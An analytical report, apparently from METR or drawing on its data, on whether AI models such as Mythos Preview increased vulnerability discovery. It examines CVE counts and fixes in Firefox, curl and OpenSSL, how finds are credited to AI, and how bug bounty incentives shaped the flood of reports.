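In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox, up to 2020. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable. Their data include the years when fuzzing spread, so the trend doesn't seem to have depended on the older tools.

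These results don't necessarily contradict Rescorla's. If more people search as flaws become scarcer, the two effects can cancel out and leave the discovery rate constant. There is some evidence that counts and effort move together. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing vulnerability fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, though this could also mean that more flaws required more people to repair them.

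A decline shows only that searchers are using up the flaws their methods can find. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that was in the code for nearly all of the period Ozment and Schechter studied. According to Lbath and colleagues, some people now expect bugs to run out once AI has searched existing code. Experience with fuzzing supports the weaker prediction that old flaws the models can find will become scarce, but new code will keep introducing more.

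### Flaws that both AI and fuzzing helped to find

Flaws found by AI and flaws found by fuzzing are now difficult to count separately. Language models write fuzz targets, so a fuzzer may find a flaw only because a model wrote the target that let it reach the code. There is a lot of room for this kind of help. Of 30 recent kernel vulnerabilities that Bursey and colleagues checked, the fuzzing system syzbot could not have found 13, and for seven of these the only obstacle was a missing description of the relevant kernel functions. If a model wrote the descriptions, syzbot might find such flaws, and the record might not mention AI.

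AI bug-finding also depends on fuzzing tools. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that its engineers built their AI system on the project's existing fuzzing infrastructure. The system discards any suspected flaw that the model can't reproduce with a test case. Mozilla had tried models such as GPT-4 without this step, but false alarms made them impractical. Many of the confirmed flaws appear as memory errors in AddressSanitizer, a crash detector that fuzzers also use, and Mozilla bases their severity ratings on those errors. A better model therefore accounts for only part of the gain, and Mozilla gives equal prominence to improvements in the surrounding software.

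Some CVE records don't distinguish bugs found with AI from those found by fuzzing or manual inspection. Mozilla, for example, groups bugs that its own staff find into a few large records, whichever method they used. A project with good fuzzing infrastructure can also start using a new model sooner than one without it, so its count may rise earlier and more steeply even if both projects get the model on the same day.

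## Firefox, curl and OpenSSL: counts in heavily audited projects

METR compares the CVE records of Firefox, curl and OpenSSL from 2025 with those from the first part of 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR audited their work but expects some mistakes remain. The last column below shows the 2026 figures scaled up to a full year.

| Project | 2025 | 2026 | Last day counted | Yearly rate in 2026 relative to 2025 |
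|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8 times |
| curl | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8.3 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 10.9 times |

Firefox seems to have had the smallest rise, but mostly because Mozilla grouped hundreds of fixed bugs into a few CVE records. Mozilla's own count of security fixes rose about twentyfold.

### Firefox's fixes up to April

In 2025, Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 security bugs a month in Firefox, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). It fixed 21 in January 2025, and the count stayed close to that level all year. In 2026, Mozilla fixed 25 in January, 61 in February, 76 in March and 423 in April, which is about as many as in the previous fifteen months combined.

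The series was steady enough before 2026 that even the February rise stands out. If the fixes followed a Poisson distribution with the 2025 average, their standard deviation would be 4.6, and February would be more than eight standard deviations above that average. The total CVE count often deviates that much without a lasting cause, but the count of Firefox fixes had not done so before. The rise therefore began about two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and a much larger one followed in April.

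Mozilla breaks down the 423 fixes by how each flaw was found. Mythos Preview found 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third each with Mythos Preview (but fixed in other releases), with other models in the same AI system, and with fuzzing and other techniques. Mythos Preview thus accounts for about 308 of the 423.

Without those finds, April would have had about 115 fixes, still five times the 2025 average and one and a half times the March count. Without any finds from Mozilla's AI system, it would have had about 78, almost the same as March. Some of the outside reporters may also have used AI.

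The release schedule made the April rise look steeper. Mozilla counts a fix in the month it ships, and all 271 fixes shipped in one release. The search probably took several weeks, so counting by discovery date would have spread the flaws over March and April.

### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in the same browser

Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers had earlier used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of them of high severity. They chose Firefox because it was a hard target. The 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found are twelve times as many as Opus 4.6 found. The share of high-severity flaws hardly changed, at 64% for Opus 4.6 and 66% for Mythos Preview.

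The two searches differed in much more than the model. Anthropic sent Mozilla the bugs it had found in February. After fixing them, Mozilla's engineers built their own search system and first used it on a small scale, with Opus 4.6, to look for sandbox escapes. A sandbox is the restricted process in which a browser runs web pages, and a sandbox escape lets an attacker out of it. The engineers watched these first sessions live and adjusted the instructions. Then they ran many jobs in parallel on temporary virtual machines, giving each job one file to search. According to Techzine, a second language model checks the first one's findings before researchers spend time on them. Much of this system was in place by the time Mozilla could try Mythos Preview, and changing the model was easy.

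The code they searched differed too. Mozilla's engineers picked files using their own judgement and automated signals, and they know better than an outsider where Firefox is weak. They could also check for duplicates in the project's private bug reports.

The series counts fixes, so the April figure partly reflects how many people Mozilla could assign to the work. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. With its usual staff, Mozilla would probably have needed months to ship the same fixes, and the monthly count would have peaked lower and stayed near that peak longer.

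Mozilla doesn't report how much computing time or money it spent on either model, so nobody can calculate a yield from its figures. The closest comparison within one system is the April breakdown, with about 308 fixes from Mythos Preview and about 37 from all other models. This eight-to-one ratio could overstate the difference between the models, because Mozilla may have given Mythos Preview most of the machine time once it was available. It could also understate the difference, because Opus 4.6 had searched first and had presumably found some of the easier flaws. Mozilla has the system to settle this by running both models on the same old version of Firefox with the same budget.

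I expect Mythos Preview would do better in such a test, because Mozilla says that better models improved every stage of its process, from finding a possible flaw to demonstrating it. I am much less sure how large the gap would be. Using the new system, Opus 4.6 had already found what Mozilla calls an "impressive amount" of previously unknown vulnerabilities, so some of the April rise would probably have happened without a new model.

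Mozilla also reports a case where the models failed. In recent years, outside researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla responded by freezing these templates in the privileged process. Its logs show that the models tried the same route many times and that the change blocked every attempt. Design changes like this can lower the count by removing a whole class of flaws before any person or model finds them.

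### 316 bugs in three CVE records

Most of the April fixes added little to the CVE count because Mozilla grouped them into roll-ups, its shared records for bugs found internally. Firefox 150 had three roll-ups, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs, so 316 bugs produced three CVE records. The 316 bugs outnumber the 271 credited to Mythos Preview because they include flaws Mozilla found through fuzzing, manual inspection and other models.

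METR's count for Firefox up to 4 August would have been 655 instead of 342 if each of the 316 bugs had had its own record. The difference was small in 2025, when Mozilla fixed about 258 security bugs and published 210 records. The old practice therefore had little effect on the count until the number of bugs found internally rose.

Mozilla has since switched to publishing a separate advisory for every bug, according to a notice in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), dated 13 October. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla is anticipating a possible change to the CVE Program's rules. They also warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

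The new practice makes Firefox's CVE count much more informative, but the huge rise between October and April comes entirely from this administrative change.

### Firefox after April

The figures after April come from single releases, and they don't all count the same thing:

| Period or release | Count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 423 | Security fixes, all releases |
| Firefox 152, 16 June | 40 | CVE records, including three roll-ups |
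| Late September release | 76 | Vulnerabilities, possibly including roll-ups |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 | CVE records, one per bug |

Mozilla (2026) doesn't state how many bugs the three roll-ups for Firefox 152 contain, so the total number of fixes could be far above 40. The other 37 records cover one bug each, which is more than Mozilla's average monthly total from all finders in 2025. Nearly all of them credit outsiders, so outside reports had also risen, as Mozilla had already noticed in the spring, though most outsiders did not have Mythos Preview.

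The September figure is from Antipov (2026), *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, and the October figure is from Arghire (2026), *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. In September, Firefox had moved to a faster schedule of about one release every two weeks. Dividing each count by the number of days it covers allows a comparison with April, when Mozilla fixed 14 security bugs a day. The rate was about 5 a day for the late September release and about 12 for Firefox 159, compared with a 2025 average of 0.7.

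Six months after the April peak, Mozilla was still fixing many times more security bugs than in 2025. The rise has lasted much longer than a typical OSS-Fuzz burst, but it could be a slower burst. In the invented project, the better model's count was still 63% of its peak after six months. We can't distinguish that kind of decline from a permanently higher level using two releases whose counts differ by more than a factor of two.

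New models and new finders may also be keeping the count high. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). By then, Mozilla had been scanning Firefox with Mythos Preview and other models for more than six months.

Whether these finds point to a better model depends on the budgets, which are unknown. Mozilla had also concentrated on selected files, and it wrote in May that it had not found all the old bugs. Some of the 81 may therefore have been in code that no earlier model had examined closely or that developers had added since.

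### curl's releases in 2026

curl is a much smaller program, with about 176,000 lines of code, and its maintainers publish almost everything about their security reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, writes that reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. He dates the start of what he calls the "high quality chaos" to about March.

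The number of real vulnerabilities grew faster than the number of reports. curl had 9 CVE records in 2025, when about 5% of reports were confirmed, so it must have received roughly 180 reports that year. At twice that rate, it would have received about 175 in 2026 by 24 June, and the 36 records published in that period imply a confirmed share of about 20%. This estimate is rough because some of those records came from reports made in 2025, but it suggests that the confirmed share quadrupled.

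Better models would have this effect, and so would software that tests each suspected flaw before anyone reports it. Curl had also stopped paying for reports, which may have discouraged people who sent in guesses. More spending on the same tools would explain the extra volume but not the higher share.

The counts by release, worked out from curl's running totals, are as follows:

| Release | Vulnerabilities fixed in curl |
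|---|---|
| All releases from January to April | 18 |
| 8.21.0, 24 June | 18 |
| 8.22.0, 2 September | 9 |
| 8.23.0, 14 October | 22 |

The 18 vulnerabilities in June were a record for one curl release, until the 22 in October. In between, curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July because they needed a rest, and some finders presumably held their reports until August. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that a serious flaw then led the maintainers to bring the October release forward. The last two rows alone therefore don't establish that discovery slowed in the summer and then more than doubled.

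Adding the two releases together removes most of this distortion. They fixed 31 vulnerabilities in sixteen weeks, just under two a week. The June release fixed 18 in about eight weeks, slightly more than two a week, so the October record is no sign of further acceleration.

Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl's maintainers confirmed 81 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November 2026. The project had published 170 CVE records in all previous years combined.

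### The AI scans of curl

Several organisations have scanned curl with AI, and Stenberg has reported in unusual detail what the maintainers made of the findings.

| Search | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, before May 2026 | Not stated | Probably a dozen or more |
| Mythos Preview, report received 6 May | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Audit by AISLE, published in autumn | Not stated | 24 |
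| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, 5 November | 45 | 5 (11%) |

AISLE is a company that searches code with its own AI tools. Its findings and those of the other two early scanners led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Most of those bugs had no effect on security.

Someone else then scanned curl with Mythos Preview for Stenberg, who had accepted an offer of access to the model through the Linux Foundation but never received it. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers agreed with one, which was of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

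Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more or better flaws than earlier AI tools, and thought any improvement was too small to matter much. But he considers all modern AI tools far better at finding flaws than traditional code analysers.

Stenberg notes that the first tools had more and easier bugs to find, and that finding new ones was slowly becoming harder. A better model that searches last can therefore find fewer bugs than a worse model that searched first, so one new vulnerability in code that three AI tools had just examined might even be a respectable result.

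The vulnerabilities found later cast doubt on this reply. When Stenberg wrote his summary, shortly after the scan, the total for 2026 was 30, including those not yet published. By mid-November it was 81, so people had found about 50 more. Most of these flaws must already have been in the code in early May. Otherwise, the developers would have added almost a third as many vulnerabilities in six months as people had found in the project's history before 2026. The earlier tools had therefore left a good deal to find, and the Mythos Preview scan missed nearly all of it. If about 50 flaws were present and the scan found one, its chance of finding any given flaw was around 2%.

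That is a fair criticism of the scan, but it is weaker evidence about the model. Nobody has published how long the scan ran, what it cost or how many times the model went over each file. AISLE's engineers, by contrast, worked on curl for about a year, and their work led to 35 published CVE records, more than any other finder's. One audit produced 24 of them, and 18 of those must have been published with the October release, because no earlier release included that many AI finds. Hundreds of other AI-assisted reports arrived in the months before November. Some of the later finders also had newer models than were available in May.

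The later finds support Stenberg's broader view that many AI tools can find flaws in curl, and that skilled people who keep searching with a good tool can do better than one pass with a famous model. They don't show that an older model would have done as well as Mythos Preview with the same software, people and budget.

They also help explain why the same model found 271 flaws in Firefox and one in curl. Firefox is a far larger program, and Mozilla ran a search system that its engineers had tuned for weeks. AI tools had also been searching curl for most of a year, whereas Mozilla had begun large-scale AI searches only in 2026. Stenberg predicts that any project that hasn't yet used AI tools will find a huge number of flaws when it does, whether with Mythos Preview or another model. Part of Firefox's April count probably came from such a first thorough search.

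### Anthropic's second attempt at curl

On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file with curl. A successful attack requires such specific conditions that a crash is much more likely. The maintainers still rated the flaw high severity, the first to get that rating since October 2023, and brought the October release forward because of it. Tong had used OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Anthropic doesn't appear to say which model the service uses, so this find and the May scan can't be used to compare models.

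curl then joined the service, and on 5 November its maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. They confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one recommended a change that would have created the very vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability.

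The confirmed share was below curl's average for the year, but the maintainers had begun to apply their stricter standard for low-severity flaws, so some of the 36 might have received CVE records a few months earlier. Because the confirmed share depends on the maintainers' standard as well as the quality of the reports, the share of reports describing a real problem is a better guide to what the tool can do.

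The difference between 20% for the Mythos Preview scan and 11% for OSS Scanner is also uninformative, because the 20% is one success in five and the true share could be anywhere from below 1% to about 72%.

### OpenSSL's rise began in January

OpenSSL went from 6 CVE records in 2025 to 39 by 5 August 2026. METR could corroborate that AI found 18 of the 39. Another 9 came from finders affiliated with AI companies or projects, but METR could not verify their method. AI was involved in finding at least 46% of the 39, and possibly 69% or more.

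The rise began well before April. OpenSSL's advisory of 27 January 2026 lists twelve vulnerabilities, twice as many as in the whole of 2025, and AISLE reported all twelve. The advisory came nine days before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and more than two months before it announced Mythos Preview. Since OpenSSL needed time to prepare the fixes, AISLE probably found most of the flaws in 2025, with models that were already available.

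The other 27 records cover about seven months and are still four and a half times the 2025 total. One company's batch explains when the rise started, but not all of its size.

### How the three rises compare in time

OpenSSL's count rose in January and Firefox's in February. If one model's release had caused the rises in all three projects, they should have started at about the same time, apart from differences in publication delay. curl had fixed 18 vulnerabilities by the end of April, twice its 2025 total, before anyone had scanned it with Mythos Preview for the maintainers. All three projects were therefore above their 2025 levels when few people had the new model.

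The starting dates fit when particular teams began searching better than any one model release. AISLE had been working on OpenSSL and curl since 2025, and Anthropic's researchers began examining Firefox early in 2026. The AI systems of late 2025 were evidently good enough to find many flaws in heavily audited code once capable people used them to search it.

Of the three series, only Firefox has a sharp second rise that coincides with Mythos Preview. It is the best candidate for a capability jump because the search system and the 2025 baseline are well documented and the fixes are numerous. But Mozilla also changed the scale of the search and the number of people repairing flaws within the same few months.

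### What small numbers allow

OpenSSL's 6 and 39 records are enough to show that its rate rose. If the records appeared independently, the true increase is very probably between about fivefold and thirtyfold. The range is wide mainly because six records are too few to estimate a normal year's count precisely.

The records are not independent. AISLE's twelve came out together, and if finds generally came out a dozen at a time, 39 records would hold about as much information as three or four separate events. There could be that many simply because two or three teams happened to choose OpenSSL in the same year. A second year of high counts would be stronger evidence than a much higher count in the first.

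curl's 9 records in 2025 were slightly more than its yearly average, so using that year as the baseline does not exaggerate the rise. The 170 records published before 2026 average about six a year since curl's first release in 1998.

Small counts are least useful for working out when a jump happened. The curl project releases a new version only about every two months, so its CVE records cannot show whether discovery accelerated in February or April. The dates when vulnerabilities were reported would be better, and curl publishes many of them. Of the three projects, only Firefox has enough fixes to show month-to-month changes.

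### Why these projects are a biased sample

Firefox, curl and OpenSSL get so much attention partly because AI found many vulnerabilities in them. AI companies have good reason to search famous, well-tested software, where a find is more impressive, and to announce their successes. A company that searched ten such projects and found nothing in seven would probably write only about the other three.

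METR's figures are consistent with this. By August, Microsoft's CVE records were running at about 2.5 times their 2025 rate. The US National Vulnerability Database, which covers all software, had already matched its 2025 total, a rate about 1.7 times that of 2025. The increases at curl and OpenSSL were several times larger. Early access to good tools and more intensive searching could also explain the difference, but generalising from these two projects would greatly overestimate the rise across all software.

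The bias is only partial, because Stenberg published the disappointing result of the Mythos Preview scan as readily as the successes of other tools, but few projects have a maintainer who does this. A fairer sample would start from a list that predates the AI finds, such as every project that has been in OSS-Fuzz since 2020, and count the security fixes in each, including projects where nobody has announced an AI search or where the search found nothing.

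## Which finds are credited to AI

Lbath and colleagues counted a CVE record as AI-credited if its credit names an AI system or its operator, or if a lab or vendor lists it among its AI finds. They found 268 such records in 2025 and 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. Although this is a more than eightfold rise, AI-credited records make up only 2.6% of the 2026 CVE records and about 4% of the increase in records over 2025.

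AI's share of the credits also stayed between 2.4 and 2.8% in every quarter of 2026, while the monthly total of records nearly quadrupled. If AI were behind most of the new records, its share would probably have grown, though it might not have, depending on who gives credit and where.

### Where credits appear

The CVE format has an optional field for crediting whoever found or reported the flaw. Credits also appear in vendors' advisories, in developers' notes on the code change that fixes the flaw, and in lists that finders publish themselves.

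Many issuers leave the credits field in CVE records empty. Syed (2026), in *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*, checked all 4,889 records from a two-week window and found credits in 46.9% of them. VulnCheck had filled in the field for 434 of its 473 records, but GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel team had filled it in for none of their 1,424. GitHub collects credits and shows them on its advisory pages but doesn't copy them into the CVE record. The kernel developer Greg KH (2026), in *Re*, replied that most issuers skip the field, partly because people squabble over who deserves credit.

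A search of the CVE credit field misses AI finds in records from GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel, which contributed much of the 2026 rise. The National Vulnerability Database is worse for this purpose because its format has no credit field. Lbath and colleagues also use published lists, which helps, but these include only finds that a lab or vendor chose to publicise.

Totals therefore depend heavily on the method. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) counts only 186 publicly attributed AI finds among 40,323 records by late July. Applying Lbath and colleagues' share to the same records would give about a thousand. At least half of the weaknesses in Verma's set are memory corruption, compared with less than a fifth in all 2026 records. That difference may reflect which programs AI companies like to search as much as what AI is good at finding.

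### Naming the method or the employer

METR looked for signs of AI in the credits of individual projects and found them in 42% of curl's 2026 records (15 of 36), 11% of Firefox's (37 of 342) and 1.3% of Microsoft's (26 of 1,927). It also separated credits that name an AI system or method from those that only name an employer in the AI business. A system or method is named in 32 of the 37 Firefox records, but in only one of the 15 curl records.

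The wording of credits varies widely in the examples VulnCheck collected in April. A FreeBSD record credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", while a wolfSSL record credits "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" without mentioning a model. An OpenSSL record names two people from AISLE and one from Anthropic, also without mentioning how they found the flaw. A finder's employer is fairly good evidence that AI was used if the company's business is searching code with AI, as AISLE's is, but it would be poor evidence at Google, where many people look for flaws in other ways.

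The 11% figure for Firefox is far too low as a measure of AI's contribution, because Mozilla grouped most of its April fixes into roll-ups, which are single records that cover multiple bugs. If each bug had its own record, the flaws that Mythos Preview found for Firefox 150 would alone make up 41% of METR's total.

Microsoft's 1.3% is hard to believe for a different reason. METR quotes the company telling customers in July to expect more security updates "as AI helps defenders discover more issues". Similarly, Garrity suspected that Google's own models and Mythos Preview were behind Chrome's rise, but found no confirmation of which tools Google had used.

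### What a flat share can mean

The AI-credited share is the product of two numbers:

AI-credited share = share of records that AI helped to find × fraction of those that credit AI

The share of finds credited to AI could stay flat for several reasons. AI might already have helped with nearly every find at the start of 2026, with a steady 2.6% of finders saying so. The share would then stay flat however fast the total number of finds grew. This would also mean that AI had replaced older methods almost completely before it added much to the total, since the total was barely above its 2025 level in the first months of the year.

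Alternatively, AI's part may have been modest and constant. If so, records found without AI grew about as fast as the others, and most of the rise had another cause. Housekeeping at GitHub and VulnCheck could be one cause in the early months. METR also mentions that fear of AI may have led companies to spend more on traditional searches. Neither looks big enough to explain the growth after April.

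The third possibility is that AI found a growing share of flaws while people credited it less often. Suppose people without AI kept finding flaws at the 2025 rate of 3,983 records a month, and AI accounted for the rest. AI's share would have risen from 18% in the first quarter to 77% in October. For the AI-credited share of all records to stay at 2.6%, the fraction of AI finds credited to AI would have had to fall from about 14% to 3.4%.

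A fall of that size is plausible. According to Lbath and colleagues, AI credits come from only a few dozen organisations a quarter, while the number of named finders has passed 10,000. An AI company gains from advertising its tool, but an ordinary researcher who uses a chatbot has little reason to mention it, and a vendor searching its own code may credit nobody. As the tools spread from AI companies to ordinary researchers and vendors, the fraction of AI finds credited to AI would fall. This explanation fits the later months best, though nobody has measured the fraction directly.

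Missing names account for only a small part of the undercount. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and even if those included every AI-credited record, just 6% of them would credit AI. The share of records that name a finder was also similar a year earlier, at roughly 46%. If the undercount is as large as the third explanation requires, most of it must come from named finders who don't mention their tools, or from vendors whose unnamed finds differ greatly from the rest.

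The flat share followed an earlier rise. AI-credited records made up about 0.6% of the total in 2025, and their share was at least four times as high by the first quarter of 2026. This rise came before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and no comparable rise followed the announcement.

### VulnCheck's list of Anthropic's finds

The best-documented count for a single finder is Garrity's at VulnCheck, which began in April with a search for the word "Anthropic" in every CVE record. Of the 75 results, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or connected products, and 40 credited Anthropic or researchers working with it. Only one of the 40 explicitly came from Project Glasswing.

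By 9 November the list had grown to 442 records, about 0.5% of the year's total, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity now also searches GitHub advisories, Linux kernel code changes and Anthropic's ledger, and reads advisories by hand to catch finds that the searches miss.

Anthropic's ledger has fewer CVE records than VulnCheck's list. Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November:

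| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |
| CVE records assigned | 230 |
| GitHub advisories assigned | 503 |

One reason for the difference is that finders' own lists can have gaps. Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that in June the ledger still lacked the FreeBSD flaw that was Glasswing's best-known find with a CVE record. Anthropic has since added it.

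By Anthropic's count, at least 399 of the 629 patched flaws, or 63%, have no CVE record. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and some only ship the fix. Nearly 33,000 candidates had not reached a maintainer, because people have to review most of them first. The number of CVE records credited to Anthropic therefore depends mostly on how quickly people process the finds.

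VulnCheck considers 442 records underwhelming for seven months. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts part of this criticism but objects that outsiders can see only the open-source side of the project. Anthropic's list omits vulnerabilities that Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products and quietly patches. The list is a reasonable lower bound on what Anthropic and its collaborators have found, but a poor estimate of what all users of Anthropic's models have found with them.

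VulnCheck and Anthropic also interpret the duplicates differently. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many of the reported findings duplicated Anthropic's other findings. If most of the 1,670 are duplicates of that kind, they are evidence of double counting at Anthropic and little evidence of how often outsiders find the same flaws.

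### Human work behind an AI find

Credits can also overstate what AI did. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a security researcher published a flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. *10 Minutes with Claude* (Sunkavally, 2026) describes the find as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human".

The flaw had been in ActiveMQ for 13 years. ActiveMQ has a web interface for administrators, with a command that connects the server to another. An attacker who can log in can use this command to make ActiveMQ start a new internal server with settings from the attacker's machine, and those settings can run any program. Each feature works as intended, but combining them is dangerous. Claude put the steps together in ten minutes. Sunkavally thinks this would have taken a person about a week.

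Sunkavally chose the program, set up a running copy for Claude to test its ideas on, and wrote a couple of basic prompts. The prompt he starts with in many projects lists the kinds of flaw to look for and to ignore, and tells Claude to study earlier vulnerabilities for weak spots. That advice helped here because the new flaw got around the fix for an old one. He also throws away many of Claude's finds because they aren't worth reporting.

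A yes-or-no label can't record this division of labour. Counting the flaw as an AI find ignores the preparation and the selection, but leaving it out ignores most of the search. The label also can't show whether somebody would have found the flaw without AI. Publicity can also affect which finds are credited to AI. Ten of the 40 records on VulnCheck's first list came from a security firm's "Month of AI-Discovered Bugs", a campaign that gave the firm a strong incentive to stress the AI's part.

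### First-time finders

Lbath and colleagues also track credits to first-time finders, which doesn't require anybody to mention AI. They count a finder as first-time if no earlier record since 2018 credits the same name. First-time finders' share of credits fell every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%, then rose to 70% in 2026. The number of different finders rose 2.6-fold, from 3,987 to 10,326, while the number of records naming a finder rose only 2.1-fold.

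Records per finder therefore fell by about a fifth. If credits grew as fast as records, newcomers received nearly nine tenths of the additional credits, and established finders received only about 30% more than before. That looks more like many new people each finding a few flaws than like experts suddenly finding far more.

AI is a likely reason that the long decline in the newcomers' share reversed, because it lowers the skill needed and the reversal came just as the tools became good. Mythos Preview is unlikely to have contributed much, because only selected organisations could use it. The newcomers are therefore better evidence for the spread of publicly available models than for a jump in frontier capability.

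The figure has weaknesses too. It may count experienced researchers as newcomers if they start using a new team name or if their earlier finds went to issuers that don't publish credits. News about AI and vulnerabilities could also have drawn in people who would have succeeded with older tools.

### From credits to bounds

No single count is right, so a range is better. The strictest count includes only records where the credit names an AI system or method, or where other evidence confirms that AI made the find. A looser count adds records that credit people who work for AI companies. For an upper bound, one can assume that AI caused every record above the 2025 rate. The table applies this approach to METR's project data and, in the last row, to Lbath and colleagues' totals.

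| Records in 2026 | AI named or confirmed | With AI employers | Above the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl (36) | 3% | 42% | 88% |
| OpenSSL (39) | 46% | 69% | 91% |
| Firefox (342) | 9% | 11% | 64% |
| Microsoft (1,927) | Not separated | 1.3% | 61% |
| All records, January to October (89,749) | Not separated | 2.6% | 56% |

For curl and OpenSSL, the looser count is probably close to correct or somewhat low. For Microsoft and the total, the range is so wide that credits are almost useless for estimating how many vulnerabilities AI found.

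The last column is an upper limit on how many records AI could have added, provided that the number of records would not have fallen without AI. It doesn't limit how many AI helped to find, because people may also use AI for finds they would have made anyway. In some projects, AI could have helped with nearly all of the finds. Clawdbytes (2026) quotes Stenberg as writing about curl that "Almost every security report now uses AI to various degrees".

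Asking finders how they made each find would narrow the range. A random sample of 200 records, with an answer for every one, would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The range would widen again if some vendors declined to answer.

Projects could also collect this information themselves. In May 2025, curl began asking everyone who reported a flaw through HackerOne whether they had used AI. The answers evidently don't reach the CVE records, since only one of the 36 names a method. The Linux kernel asks for bugs found with an LLM to be treated as public, which works only if reporters admit to using one. However, the kernel's CVE records don't include credits.

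Lbath and colleagues recommend that records name the tool behind each find. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let AI labs issue records for flaws they find in other people's software. Its minimum requirements include human validation and reproducible evidence but not the name of the tool, though readers could recognise such records by their issuer. A lab in the pilot could publish 72 hours after contacting a supplier that doesn't issue its own records, if nobody else has assigned an identifier by then. The number of AI-credited records could therefore rise sharply when the pilot starts, even if the labs find no more flaws than before.

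## Bug bounty statistics and the incentives to report

CVE records leave out the reports that maintainers reject. Bug bounty programmes count those as well, and they also know what they paid for the rest, so their figures give some idea of how accurate finders are and what a find is worth. A programme produces four series, which are connected:

payouts = submissions × confirmed share × average price per confirmed flaw

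The price differs from the other three because the programme sets it. It changes when someone rewrites the programme's rules, which may be months after flaws have become easier to find.

| Series | Capability jump | Cheap low-quality reports | Higher rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Confirmed share | Rises | Falls | Can go either way, as both experts and guessers join |
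| Payouts | Rise, unless the programme cuts its rewards | Hardly change | Rise |
| Price per flaw | Falls later, if the programme reacts | Hardly changes | Rises at once |

A simple calculation explains why LLMs could produce a flood of bad reports before they could find many real flaws. For someone who only wants the money, sending a report is worthwhile if

chance of acceptance > cost of the report ÷ reward

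With a reward of $1,220, a report that takes $60 worth of work breaks even if it has about a 5% chance of acceptance. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $2, a chance of about 0.16% is enough. Without a reward, a speculative report earns no money even if it is accepted.

### curl with and without a bounty

curl started its bounty in April 2019. Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, gives the results after about five and a half years. The project had received 477 reports, of which 73 described real vulnerabilities and 92 described ordinary bugs. It had paid $84,260, or $1,220 per rewarded flaw, at roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Only 27 people had earned a reward, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, had found 25 of the 69 rewarded flaws. A busy or idle year for one person could therefore have changed the count noticeably.

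In 2025 the number of reports more than doubled, while the share confirmed as vulnerabilities fell to about 5%. According to the website CoClaw's summary of Stenberg's posts, three or four members of the seven-person security team each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 per confirmed vulnerability.

Stenberg (2026) announced the closure on 26 January in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*. He has also given the end date as 1 February, the first day without rewards. By then the bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the rewards had created "too strong incentives" to invent problems.

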